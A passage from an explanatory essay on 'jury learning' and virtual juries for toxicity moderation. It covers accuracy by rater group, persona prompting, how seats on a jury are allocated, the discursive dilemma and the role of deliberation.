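| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The standard classifier's error was 35 percent higher for Black raters than for Asian raters. With jury learning, the difference was about 5 percent. The jury learning model's error was lowest for Hispanic raters, even though they were the smallest group, with 424 in the test set compared with 9,087 White raters. When Gordon and colleagues asked moderators to design juries, the MAE for the jurors the moderators chose was 0.62 with jury learning and 1.05 with the standard classifier.

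This is good evidence that the model doesn't simply give minority raters the majority's opinions. If it did, its error for Black raters would have stayed close to 1.12. But the breakdown by gender covers only men and women, so it doesn't show how well the model predicts non-binary raters.

MAE also doesn't measure the direction of an error. A model that predicts every Black rater's scores 0.65 points too low has the same MAE as one whose predictions are 0.65 too low half the time and 0.65 too high otherwise. Only the first would make a jury with more Black members consistently too lenient. No model could bring the error to zero, since people sometimes score the same comment differently when they rate it again.

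### How far averaging helps

A verdict depends on the jury's average, so errors about individual jurors matter less if they cancel out. Gordon and colleagues tested this on comments with ten ratings, because none in the data had the twelve needed for a full jury. They treated each comment's ten raters as a jury and compared the mean of their actual scores with the mean of their predicted scores. Across 550 of these juries, the mean absolute error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

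If the ten errors on a comment were independent, averaging would divide the typical error by √10, from 0.61 to about 0.19. The observed error of 0.27 is 40 percent larger, as one would expect if the model tends to be wrong about several jurors in the same direction.

A short calculation gives an idea of how much error the jurors share. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors for any two jurors on the same comment. If the errors are similar in size and roughly bell-shaped, the expected MAE for a jury of *n* people is

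0.61 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*)

With ten jurors and an MAE of 0.27, *r* is about 0.11. This correlation is weak, but it limits how much extra jurors can reduce the error. A jury of twelve would have an error of about 0.26, and no number of jurors would bring it below about 0.20. Drawing 100 juries doesn't remove the error that the jurors share. With the threshold for "toxic" at 1, an error of 0.20 can reverse the verdict on any comment whose true average is between 0.8 and 1.2.

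The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different subsets of comments. The 0.61 is for the 5,000 test comments, and the 0.27 is for the few that had ten ratings. If those few were harder to predict, with an individual error of 0.85, independent errors alone would produce an error of 0.27 in the average of ten ratings. Gordon and colleagues don't report the individual error for those comments.

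The advantage over the standard classifier also depends on the juries being small. Gordon and colleagues explain that with only ten raters, the average depends heavily on who they are, and the standard classifier doesn't account for this. In a larger group, more of the individual differences would cancel out, and the advantage would probably shrink. The ten raters were also just the people who had scored the comment, so the test doesn't cover juries that a practitioner has composed. For the moderators' juries, the researchers could measure errors in predicting individual jurors but had no actual verdicts to compare with the modeled ones.

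### Why group traits add so little

Group membership, by which a practitioner fills the seats, predicts ratings only weakly. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much it adds when a model already learns from each person's own ratings. They used 111,780 ratings by 5,002 of Kumar and colleagues' raters and compared three models:

- The basic model had a shared language model and a separate output layer for each rater.
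- The group model added a layer for each group of raters, such as everyone aged 25 to 34. The researchers tried gender, age, education and sexual orientation in turn.
- The control model had the same extra layers but assigned raters to groups at random. It showed whether any gain came from the traits or only from the larger network.

None of the differences between the models was statistically significant. The researchers scored the models out of 100 by macro-averaged F1, which counts both missed cases and false alarms and gives toxic and non-toxic ratings equal weight. For women, the basic model scored 62.23, the group model 62.25 and the control model 62.41. For men, the scores were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63, in the same order. The sample had only 23 non-binary raters, and the models' scores for them varied so much between runs that the test provides little evidence about that group.

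This result is compatible with differences between groups' average ratings, which Kumar and colleagues did find. But a group's average leaves out most of what distinguishes its members, so using it to predict an individual's ratings can lead to errors, a problem known as the ecological fallacy. The 20 ratings a model has from a person already reflect any effect of that person's age or gender, along with attitudes and experiences that demographic categories don't record.

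This also affects how to read the earlier figures. Gordon and colleagues showed that individual information improves on group information, but they didn't test individual information alone, so their group embeddings may contribute less to the full model than the fall from 0.90 to 0.81 suggests. Orlikowski and colleagues caution that the two studies are only partly comparable. Their own study sorted ratings into toxic and non-toxic instead of predicting a score, and it tested one trait at a time, though combinations might matter more.

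Two years later, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) did test combinations. The researchers trained Llama 3, an openly available language model, on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. The raters had judged the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness or sentiment of texts, or the safety of conversations with chatbots. With each text, the model received the rater's demographic details (age, gender, race and education), an identification number for the rater, both, or neither.

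When the model predicted how familiar raters would judge new texts, the raters' traits helped somewhat and their identification numbers helped much more. Adding the traits to the numbers brought no substantial further gain. For new raters, neither noticeably improved predictions over the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues found that, among familiar raters, traits mainly improved predictions for those whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, the model can use that description to identify her and link her to her past ratings. Traits did not consistently improve predictions for raters with common profiles. A narrowly described jury seat, such as one for a Black LGBTQ+ woman, may therefore appear well modeled only because the software has learned the rating habits of the few people who fit that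 description.

Orlikowski and colleagues cite a conflicting 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, in which traits predicted individual ratings better than identification numbers did. Traits may also matter more when comments attack the group concerned. Kumar and colleagues collected toxic comments of all kinds, but Orlikowski and colleagues expected in 2023 that group layers would help more with data about the groups being modeled. Practitioners are most likely to reserve jury seats for a group in these cases, so it would be worth testing such comments separately.

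### Results from 2025 and 2026

In a competition that Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, teams had to predict how particular raters had labeled texts in four datasets. The table compares the best system on each task with a simple rule that always gives the most common label:

| Task | Number of raters | Best system's error | Error of the simple rule |
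|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply is ironic | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| How sarcastic a reply is | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| How closely two questions match in meaning | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether one statement supports or contradicts another | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

For irony and for supporting statements, the error is the share of wrong labels. For the other two tasks, it is the average distance between the model's prediction and the rater's score, divided by the scale's range.

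The strong results in the last two rows come from conditions that a virtual jury rarely has. Each dataset had only four raters, who had each labeled about 350 to 400 training items and explained their choices in writing, and the best systems used those explanations. Each test also had only 50 items.

The irony and sarcasm datasets are closer to jury learning, with hundreds of raters and far fewer labels from each. On irony, the simple rule was right 68 percent of the time and the best system 71 percent, and no other team did significantly better than the rule. On sarcasm, the best system reduced the average error from about 1.2 points to 0.8 on a six-point scale. The task makes a large difference, so a platform that wants a jury to judge something else can't assume it will do as well as it did on sarcasm or toxicity.

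*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the system that won the competition overall. The system gives a language model as many of a rater's earlier labels as will fit in the prompt, along with the rater's demographic details, and has it predict the next label. On average, 16 earlier labels fit in the prompt for the irony task and 29 for the sarcasm task. The researchers first trained the model on other datasets in which people disagree, then on each competition dataset.

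They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the demographic details, the error on sarcasm stayed at 0.156 and the error on irony rose only from 0.289 to 0.295. When the prompt contained just one of the rater's earlier labels, the errors rose to 0.185 and 0.305. This supports the finding of Orlikowski and colleagues with a different method. The runner-up, which Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, also relied on examples of each rater's past labels and had errors of 0.172 on sarcasm and 0.300 on irony.

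Both systems prompt a language model, but they are rater-level models because each prediction about a person starts from labels that person gave. They therefore need enough labels from each person. *Beyond Majority Voting* identifies the same constraint in a simpler design that trains a separate model on each rater's labels alone. In that design, raters with few labels get weaker models, which worsen the combined result.

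On present evidence, models predict familiar raters better than a model of the average rater does, even when each rater has supplied only 20 or 30 labels. The gain ranges from slight to substantial. The competition results don't show whether anyone has improved on jury learning's 0.61, since the tasks and scales differ. Larger language models may well do better. When Sorensen and Choi tested models without extra training, one with 12 billion parameters had an error of 0.336 on irony, which was worse than the simple rule, and one with 27 billion had an error of 0.312.

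### Language models that play a type

Persona prompting is much cheaper because it relies on patterns in the language model's training text instead of recorded labels. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that this text is a poor source. People seldom state their identity when they write online, and text that mentions an identity may well come from an outsider describing the group.

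The test of this argument involved 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each question, about 100 answers came from members of a group, about 100 from outsiders imitating a member, and about 100 from each of four language models playing a member. The test measured whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or the imitators'.

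When asked what life is like for a member of the group, the models often answered more like the imitators than like actual members. Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models were significantly closer to the imitators in 23 of these for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. One model, playing a person with impaired vision, began its opinion on immigration by saying that it might not be able to "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border".

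The models' answers also varied less than those of real group members on every question and nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five positions, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of them in 100 attempts. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4's text became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's.

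The toxicity ratings were an exception. Wang and colleagues found no tendency for the models to resemble the imitators in these tasks, because identity made little difference to the answers. They conclude that persona prompting may be acceptable for some labeling work, such as datasets that would cost too much to label by hand. It is a problem for a jury, however, if a model gives almost the same toxicity rating whichever persona it plays, because changing the jury's composition then has little effect on the verdict. The evidence is thin, since the toxicity test used three messages and varied only race.

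Wang and colleagues ran their models in the summer of 2023. They expect the problems to persist as long as developers train models to predict online text, but their experiment can't confirm that. Later results are consistent with this expectation. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) asked language models to label hate speech and abuse using the personas of human raters. The models used some of the demographic traits and neglected others, and their labels tended towards the aggregate view. When Orlikowski and colleagues prompted Llama 3 with traits but didn't train it on ratings, the traits sometimes improved its predictions and sometimes made them worse.

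Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, which repeated 12 published experiments with simulated participants. One experiment examined whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses, and another whether students overestimate how comfortable their peers are with campus drinking. The researchers gave ten language models four kinds of instructions, from no description of the participant to a demographic profile or a full backstory. They simulated 6,588 participants with each combination of model and instructions.

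Liu and colleagues estimated the probability that the simulated and human data support the same conclusion about an effect. This probability ranged from 0.36 to 0.59 across the 40 combinations. They also scored agreement on the size of the effects, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than between unrelated numbers. The highest score was 0.29. Compared with no description, a demographic profile improved agreement on the conclusions for six models and reduced it for four.

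Several of these models were lighter versions of their developers' strongest ones, so the scores may understate what persona prompting can do. But the test is easier than a virtual jury's task, because it compares the results of whole experiments, and a simulated population could reproduce an average effect without any of its members matching a real person.

### What agreement with recorded labels shows

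Tests on held-back ratings show whether a model can reproduce the labels that particular people gave to similar items. Jury learning's test comments came from the same three websites and the same survey as its training comments. Its error of 0.61 is therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle slang that appeared later, or a platform where people joke differently.

The tests also leave out group members who never rated anything. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that all the raters in their test data had also appeared in the training data, and jury learning likewise needs past ratings from every juror. A model may predict a group's average well even if it can't predict individual strangers, so Llama 3's failure to predict new raters from their traits doesn't show that it would get a group's average wrong. Opinion polls routinely estimate averages without predicting individuals,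 but they depend on a representative sample, which Kumar and colleagues' raters were not. To find out whether a modeled jury reflects Black women in general, researchers would have to recruit a new, representative sample of Black women, ask them to rate comments, and compare their average with the modeled verdict.

Even a close match wouldn't show whether the raters endorse the predictions, because in these accuracy tests the researchers compared predictions with stored labels and didn't ask the raters whether a platform could act on them. A rater may also accept a prediction that is off by a full point, as long as the jury as a whole reaches a decision that seems fair.

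## Studies of who chooses the jury's members

Even if a model predicted every rater perfectly, someone would still have to choose which raters sit on the jury. In jury learning the practitioner chooses, and Gordon and colleagues studied how moderators of online communities would make that choice.

### Juries that moderators designed

The researchers recruited 18 moderators, 17 of whom worked on the chat platform Discord, and paid each $40 for a 30- to 45-minute survey. All were under 35. Nine were men, four were women, four were non-binary, and one withheld their gender. Twelve were White, two were Asian, three were multiracial, and one withheld their race.

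The moderators imagined a social media company, YourPlatform, that was choosing between a standard classifier and a virtual jury. Each looked at one of five sets of sample comments and then filled twelve seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers left two juries out of the analysis because the moderators who designed them had used "Other" to mean "anyone", but the software reserved those seats for raters who had described themselves as "Other".

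The implicit jury in the original data was 74 percent White. The other 16 juries had 2.9 times its share of non-White jurors, or about nine of the twelve seats, and 31.5 times its share of non-binary jurors. If non-binary raters made up about 1 percent of the implicit jury, as they did of all raters, they held nearly four seats on these juries. Men and women both had smaller shares than on the implicit jury, although Gordon and colleagues name women among the common targets of online harassment.

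Thirteen moderators said they had aimed for diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. When asked why some groups should have more say than others, seven mentioned experience or knowledge of the issue and six mentioned marginalization or past harm. Six expected the jury to rate more comments as toxic, so some may have chosen members partly to get that result. One researcher sorted the answers into themes, so the counts are approximate.

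The same moderators might have chosen quite different juries if the form had offered other categories. It listed seven options for race, six of them non-White, and four for gender. A moderator who wanted equal representation and divided the seats evenly among women, men and non-binary people would give each group four, which is close to the number non-binary jurors received.

On average, the juries reversed 13.6 percent of a standard classifier's decisions, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points across moderators. The reversals tended to affect more divisive comments. Pairs of raters disagreed 46.4 percent of the time about the comments whose verdicts changed and 37.2 percent of the time about the rest.

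These reversals can't all be attributed to the moderators' choices, because the comparison changed the software as well as the jury's makeup. A virtual jury with the dataset's own makeup would probably have reversed some decisions too, and the 13.6 percent figure doesn't separate those reversals from the ones that depended on the new makeup.

The groups represented on the juries also had no part in deciding how many seats each group got. The 18 moderators decided how many seats Black and Hispanic raters should have, but none of them reported being solely Black or Hispanic. Gordon and colleagues repeated the study with ordinary platform users and added a survey on legitimacy, but those users, like the moderators, were dividing seats on an imaginary platform.

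### How much a seat can change

The effect of a single seat depends on how far the groups disagree. Suppose the mean predicted toxicity of a comment is 0.6 for group A and 1.5 for group B. With six seats for each group, the jury's mean is 1.05 ("toxic"), but with seven for A and five for B, it is 0.975 ("not toxic").

Moving one seat from one group to the other changes the mean by one-twelfth of the difference between the groups, which here is 0.9 / 12 = 0.075. If the groups differed by only 0.1, the mean would change by less than 0.01. Whoever allocates the seats therefore has the most power over comments that divide the groups and score close to the threshold.

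Chance also strongly affects small panels. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford AI researchers develop new algorithm for more inclusive content moderation* (2022), Gordon estimated that relabeling a toxicity dataset with different random raters would reverse "something like 40%" of its labels. Drawing 100 juries reduces the influence of chance, so the outcome depends more on whoever sets the juries' composition.

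The counterfactual jury, the smallest change in seats that would reverse a verdict, shows how much the verdict depends on that person's choice. Let *p*ₖ be the number of seats that group *k* has now, *p*ₖ* the number it would have on the new jury, and *s*ₖ its predicted score for the comment. If the current verdict is "not toxic", the software looks for whole numbers *p*ₖ* that minimize

Σ (*p*ₖ − *p*ₖ*)²

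under three conditions:

- The new jury still has twelve seats: Σ *p*ₖ* = 12.
- No group has a negative number of seats: *p*ₖ* ≥ 0.
- The new mean is above the threshold: Σ *p*ₖ* *s*ₖ / 12 > 1.

In the example, the jury with seven seats for A and five for B finds the comment not toxic. Moving one seat from A to B raises the mean to 1.05, and the squared distance between the old and new seat counts is (7 − 6)² + (5 − 6)² = 2. No smaller change is possible, so the counterfactual jury has six seats for each group.

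Squaring the differences penalizes large changes to any one group. Moving two seats from group A to group B gives a total of 8, but taking one seat from each of two groups and giving one to each of two others gives only 4. If both changes would reverse the verdict, the software picks the second, whether or not anyone could justify it.

No counterfactual jury exists if every group's predicted score is below 1, because no allocation of seats among those groups can then produce a toxic verdict. A user who suspects the platform of packing the jury would need another explanation for the verdict. But a practitioner who wants a particular verdict could also use the search to find the least noticeable way of getting it.

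### Rules for dividing the seats

A platform can limit its power over who sits on the jury by committing to a selection rule in advance, but it still has to choose the rule. The Stanford Daily reported that the jury learning team hoped to develop an ethical framework to guide practitioners.

*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) compares three ways of weighting demographic groups when estimating a population's opinions. It uses software-generated perspectives rather than real raters' labels, but the same rules can divide the seats on a jury. The first weights each group by its share of the population, and the second weights all groups equally. The third, inverse weighting, bases a group's weight on the share of the population outside it, which favors small groups.

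Suppose three groups make up one-half, one-third and one-sixth of a platform's users, and their predicted scores for a comment are 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5:

| Rule | Seats, from largest group to smallest | Jury's mean | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population share | 6, 4, 2 | 0.93 | Not toxic |
| Equal seats | 4, 4, 4 | 1.07 | Toxic |
| Inverse weighting | 3, 4, 5 | 1.13 | Toxic |

Allocating jury seats by population share gives every person an equal claim, but someone must decide which population counts. A platform's users may differ from a country's residents, and the people a comment attacks may belong to neither group. Small groups can also object that they will nearly always lose. On a jury of twelve, a group with less than about 4 percent of the population gets no seats after rounding.

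In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) tested how proportional representation would affect different groups. They used judgments by 16,221 of Kumar and colleagues' raters on whether comments should be removed. In each simulation, they drew a pool of 20 moderators with a chosen makeup. For each comment, one randomly selected member who had rated it decided whether it stayed. They then measured how much the removals reduced the average toxicity of the remaining comments, as rated by each group.

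Proportional representation did not protect all groups equally. The researchers simulated four realistic pools, one of which matched the U.S. population. Across the four, perceived toxicity fell by 10.6 to 13.5 percent for Black raters, the smallest reduction for any racial group. It fell by 9.3 to 11.4 percent for lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) raters and by 14 to 18 percent for other raters. LGB raters did better than others only when they made up more than about 40 percent of the pool, or about five seats in twelve.

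Chen and Lee also simulated decisions by majority vote among five moderators. Few raters had judged the same comments, so the researchers trained a model to predict which comments each rater would remove, and in effect ran small virtual juries. With these juries, LGB raters had to make up about 70 percent of the pool to reach equal protection, and Black raters had to make up about 60 percent to match White raters. Each simulation varied only one trait, but meeting both thresholds at once would require at least 30 percent of the pool to be both Black and LGB, so a platform is unlikely to equalize protection for every group by giving each one more seats.

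The measure favors strict pools, since removing more comments usually leaves less toxicity, and it doesn't account for the loss of posts that people wanted to keep. The simulations with one decision-maker may also exaggerate how well moderators protect their own group. Each comment had only about five ratings, so a moderator's own rating could make up much of her group's score for it. Unless the calculation excludes that rating, removing what she finds toxic almost automatically lowers the toxicity her group perceives. The majority-of-five simulations are less prone to this problem because most of the panel members had never rated the comment, and in those simulations groups still gained protection as their representation grew.

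Giving each group equal seats treats groups, rather than individuals, as having equal claims. In the example above, each member of the smallest group has three times the influence of a member of the largest. Whoever draws up the list of groups also gains power, because splitting "Asian" into "East Asian" and "South Asian" could double the number of seats for Asian raters. Inverse weighting goes further by treating a group's small size as a reason for extra influence. That may help a persecuted minority, but it would equally help a small group that enjoys harassing others.

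Exposure to harm is a more direct reason to give a group extra seats. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) proposes weighting people by what they have at stake, so that a large group with little to lose can't automatically override a small one that bears the consequences. It acknowledges that stakes can be uncertain, hard to compare or strategically reported, and recommends checking whether the result holds under other plausible ways of measuring them. In moderation, the person whose post may be removed also has a stake, and a jury made up only of likely targets would leave that person out.

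People less exposed to a harm may also be poor judges of what more exposed people want. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) surveyed 2,449 people in the United States and the United Kingdom about using AI to speed up welfare decisions at some loss of accuracy. Welfare claimants could be more averse to this trade than other people, who could misjudge claimants' preferences. The survey covered benefits, not toxic comments, but it supports giving jury seats to people who have suffered the harm rather than to sympathetic outsiders.

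Moderators also gave expertise as a reason, which assumes that some people can judge an item better than others. That assumption is easier to defend for a medical diagnosis than for an insult. *The Last Vote* (2025) proposes a formula for combining the risk priorities of seven groups, including technical experts, affected communities and industry representatives. A group's score rises with its expertise and with how much it is affected. The formula exponentiates each score and divides the result by the total to get the group's weight, so one extra point multiplies a group's weight relative to any other group's by about 2.7. Affected people could object that whoever scores expertise, and decides how much it counts relative to impact, has already settled much of the outcome.

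A jury's composition can also vary with the item being judged, which Gordon and colleagues call a conditional jury. They compare it to peer review, in which editors choose different reviewers for each paper. This approach assumes that software can recognize whom a comment concerns. Their sample code, meant only as an illustration, shows how that can fail. It looks first for "#metoo" and checks for "#blm" only if the first tag is missing. For a tweet about Black women that carries both tags, the jury would have six seats reserved for women and none reserved for Black raters. For a tweet with neither tag, it would have no extra seats for either group.

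A language model could recognize the subject more flexibly, but might not apply the same rule every time. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) had a model assign weights to stakeholders while scoring several variants under one query. The weights should have stayed the same because the query did, but they drifted. With five stakeholders, the drift changed the final score by an average of 10.7 percent of the typical spread between variants, and by more than 37.7 percent in one case in twenty. Most of the variation in scores had other causes, but a small shift in weights could still reverse the verdict on a comment near the threshold, and the comment's author could reasonably ask why the jury had changed.

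### Missing categories and small pools

These rules can use only the information in a dataset. The moderators could not reserve a seat for a Muslim, a disabled person or someone who had left an abusive relationship, because the form covered only race, gender and politics. Gordon and colleagues suggest letting practitioners choose jurors by reading what raters wrote about themselves in open text boxes. They also hope that software will be able to group like-minded raters without demographic labels.

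The available categories are often weak predictors of what a rater wants. Chen and Lee estimated that, with other traits held constant, women would remove a comment 33 percent of the time and men 30 percent. Replacing twelve men with twelve women would therefore add only about a third of a vote for removal, on average. Jury learning might fail to capture even this difference, because it uses toxicity ratings, and women's ratings were no higher than men's.

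The pool of raters also limits the choice of jurors. Moderators sometimes asked for more people with a combination of traits than the dataset contained, so Gordon and colleagues had to drop an average of 4 percent of the requested juror profiles. That is about half a seat per jury, but the dropped profiles had the rarest combinations of traits, which are the most important to include in an intersectional jury.

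A dataset may have enough people from a group to fill a jury seat but too few to represent the group. The moderators gave non-binary jurors nearly a third of the seats, while Chen and Lee left out the same dataset's non-binary raters because there were too few of them for the simulations.

### Courts, assemblies and stakeholders

In American courts, as Gordon and colleagues point out, the parties argue over who should serve on the jury. Lawyers on both sides may well try to choose jurors who favor their case. They question potential jurors, a process called voir dire, and some hire consultants to help predict how those jurors will vote. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) compares such consultants with statistical models that use the same pretrial questionnaires, and examines whether attitudes predict a juror's leanings better than demographic traits do.

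Unlike a trial lawyer, a practitioner who composes a virtual jury has no opponent and can see the predicted verdict before settling on the jurors. Choosing the composition before seeing its effects on real cases would remove some of this advantage, but it would also prevent practitioners from learning by experiment, as the interface encourages them to do.

In *Komitee Equal Shares*, Yang and Scheurer (2025) describe citizens' assemblies as randomly selected groups, broadly representative of the population, that discuss a policy with help from experts and facilitators. One such assembly in Ireland shaped referendums on abortion and climate policy. Jury learning also selects jurors at random, but only from people who once took a paid survey and only within quotas the practitioner sets. Random selection prevents an assembly's organizers from handpicking members, but they also keep some discretion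 because they must decide which traits make the assembly representative.

People with a stake in the decisions can also set the weights. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, the Pittsburgh nonprofit behind the virtual democracy project. All but one of the participants they asked thought a group's influence should depend on its role. On average, participants gave 46 percent of the votes to the nonprofit's staff, 24 percent to organizations that received food, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. They favored the staff for knowing the whole operation. Even donors gave their own group little weight, since they have no further part in the process once the food leaves their doors.

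These participants gave reasons for the weights and accepted less influence for themselves. The moderators' study could not show whether the groups on its juries would do the same. But Lee and colleagues divided each group's votes equally among its members, and only three staff members took part, so each had about 15 votes out of 100. Each of the eight recipient organizations' representatives had three, if all of their models voted.

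The people who ate the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients knew little about how the service worked and that the nonprofit had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organizations represented them. Most participants had answered an email from the nonprofit, and all but one were White. The researchers planned to recruit more people from minority groups next. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues describe identifying and reaching all the relevant groups as a continuing practical challenge for such projects.

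People may accept unequal influence in other settings too. Participants in *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024) voted on how a language model should behave, using tokens that the researchers divided either equally or in a 20/80 split. Average satisfaction under the four voting schemes ranged from 3.89 to 4.17 out of 5, and a scheme with unequal tokens scored highest. But the participants were judging a vote they had cast themselves, and people modeled as jurors don't cast their own votes.

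A more recent experiment selected residents at random and let them set the weights. Each year, a foundation in the Swiss city of Winterthur invites about forty randomly selected residents to distribute money for cultural projects. Yang and Scheurer report that in 2025, 38 residents defined eight "impact fields" (goals such as inclusion or creativity) and set their relative importance online. They discussed the proposals in groups, each devoted to one field, and then voted individually. An algorithm gave every resident an equal virtual budget and every field a budget based on its weight. It funded a project only if these budgets could together cover its cost. The residents distributed 378,901 Swiss francs among 43 of 121 proposals, and receipts showed how much of each project's support came from individuals and how much from the fields.

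The Winterthur residents gave weight to goals instead of dividing power among demographic groups. Forum users could similarly decide how much weight to give protection from harassment relative to freedom to argue, and have jurors chosen at random. They would still need a way to judge each comment by those goals, and toxicity ratings alone wouldn't be enough. The residents cast their own votes after discussing the proposals, so their experience doesn't show that people would accept models voting for them.

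### A jury as someone to blame

A platform that controls a jury's composition can still present the verdict as somebody else's decision. Gordon and colleagues trace the risk that platforms will evade blame and avoid broad policy positions to two questions their design leaves open: who operates the tool, and how the jury fits into the rest of the moderation system. The second includes which comments go to a jury, when to create a new one, and what happens if a human moderator disagrees with the jury.

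Decisions about which cases go to a jury, when to replace it, and whether to follow its verdicts can matter more than who sits on it. A platform could send controversial deletions to a jury but quietly handle posts by advertisers or politicians itself. It could replace a jury whose verdicts were causing trouble, or follow the jury only when its own moderators agreed. It could do all this even if each published verdict came from a diverse panel with an accurate model of every member.

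Publishing the jury's composition would let outsiders challenge it, but would address only part of this problem. A user whose post is removed might learn that the jury had six women and six men and that 58 percent of them were predicted to find the post toxic. To hold the platform responsible, the user would also need to know who chose the jury's composition, who set the threshold and who sent the post to a jury.

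## Comparisons with groups that deliberate

Even when a platform is open about how its virtual jury works, the verdict combines twelve separate predictions, whereas real jurors talk before they vote. The question of whether combined private answers can count as a group's judgment predates machine learning, and it arises even when everyone's answers are known exactly.

### Majorities that contradict each other

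Suppose a forum removes a comment only if it targets a protected group and is an attack. Three jurors judge a sarcastic remark about refugees:

| Juror | Targets a protected group? | Is an attack? | Remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three jurors apply the policy correctly. Yet the majority accepts both conditions for removal, and only Ana would remove the comment.

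Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Mongin (2018) recounts that Kornhauser and Sager first described the problem in courts with several judges, and the political philosopher Philip Pettit extended it to any group that makes decisions. Such a group can vote on each condition and apply the policy to the results (the premise-based method), which would remove the comment, or vote directly on removal (the conclusion-based method), which would keep it. Mongin notes that legal scholars have no clear-cut solution for courts. A judge sitting alone never has to choose between the methods because both give the same answer.

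A cleverer voting rule would not help. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) contains a proof that no rule can always produce complete and consistent group judgments while meeting three modest conditions:

- The rule works for any consistent set of judgments that each member may hold.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It treats all statements alike, so that the same pattern of support leads to the same result whatever the statement is about.

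The three jurors show why. Each of the statements "the comment targets a protected group", "the comment is an attack" and "the comment does not do both" has the support of two jurors, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the group also contradicts itself, because it then believes that the comment does not target a protected group, is not an attack, and does both. A group can avoid contradiction only by giving up one of the conditions. The premise-based method gives up equal treatment of statements, since votes on the first two settle the third.

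A virtual jury that predicts only final labels always uses the conclusion-based method. That may be the better choice here, because two of the three jurors want the comment to stay. But the platform can't give the person who reported the comment a reason that the jury supports. It can't say that the comment isn't an attack, or that it targets nobody, because a majority of jurors disagrees with each statement.

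A removal can lack a reason in the same way. Suppose the forum removes any post that contains a threat or a slur. One juror sees only a threat, another sees only a slur, and the third sees neither. Two of the three would remove the post, but a majority rejects each ground for removal. The jury could not answer an author who reasonably asked which rule the post broke.

These splits can occur often. If 65 percent of a large jury accepts each condition for removal, and jurors' answers to the two questions are unrelated, only about 42 percent (0.65 × 0.65) will accept both. Under the same assumption, a majority will accept each condition but not both whenever the conditions have equal support of between 50 and about 71 percent. The split is less common if jurors who see a target also tend to see an attack, as they probably do for many comments.

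The toxicity ratings in jury learning don't follow a written rule. Raters decided for themselves what makes a comment toxic, so two who both gave a 3 may have had different objections. A platform could instead ask raters about each condition of a written rule and train a model on each set of answers. This would require new data, because the survey by Kumar and colleagues asked for reasons only from raters who found a comment toxic. It would not have recorded Ben's opinion that the remark targets refugees. Practitioners would also have to choose between the two methods, and could pick the one that gives the verdict they prefer.

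A group that meets can notice the contradiction. Ana might ask Ben why he doesn't see an attack and learn that he took the remark as a quotation. They might still disagree, but they could decide together whether to vote on the conditions or on removal.

### What discussion could add

Gordon and colleagues chose to leave out deliberation. They describe the social behavior in real juries as complex and say it can help or hinder justice. Other researchers have tried to reduce disagreement among raters by writing clearer instructions or asking the raters to resolve it among themselves, but Gordon and colleagues expect much disagreement to remain on questions such as what counts as harassment.

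Deliberation may give a decision authority even when people still disagree. When jurors have to defend their votes, the person who loses gets reasons to examine and perhaps challenge on appeal, whereas a tally alone gives that person only the numbers to dispute.

Discussion also lets jurors correct themselves. Suppose eleven jurors rate a comment at 0.5 and the twelfth, who recognizes a coded threat, rates it at 4. The mean is 0.79, below jury learning's threshold of 1, so the comment stays. A virtual jury counts only the ratings, so what the twelfth juror knows can't change the others' ratings. In a discussion, the twelfth juror could explain the code. If that persuaded three others to raise their ratings to 3, the mean would be 1.42 and the comment would come down.

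A dissenter who persuades nobody may still have reason to accept the result after a fair hearing. This reason is weaker than agreement, and it depends on the others having listened. When a modeled juror is outvoted, neither it nor the rater it models has had a hearing.

Discussion can also make a group's judgments worse. Gordon and colleagues mention group polarization, the tendency of people who lean one way to lean further that way after talking. A jury whose members all start near 1.3 might finish near 2, because most of the arguments they hear favor the side they were already on. Influence is also rarely equal, because confident speakers talk more and people who are used to being ignored may say little about the harms they know best.

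*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) reviews evidence that deliberation can both harm and help group judgment. Groups tend to dwell on information everyone already has and neglect what only one member knows. Social influence can also narrow the variety of opinions that makes an average accurate. But genuine dissent can improve decisions when members know different things.

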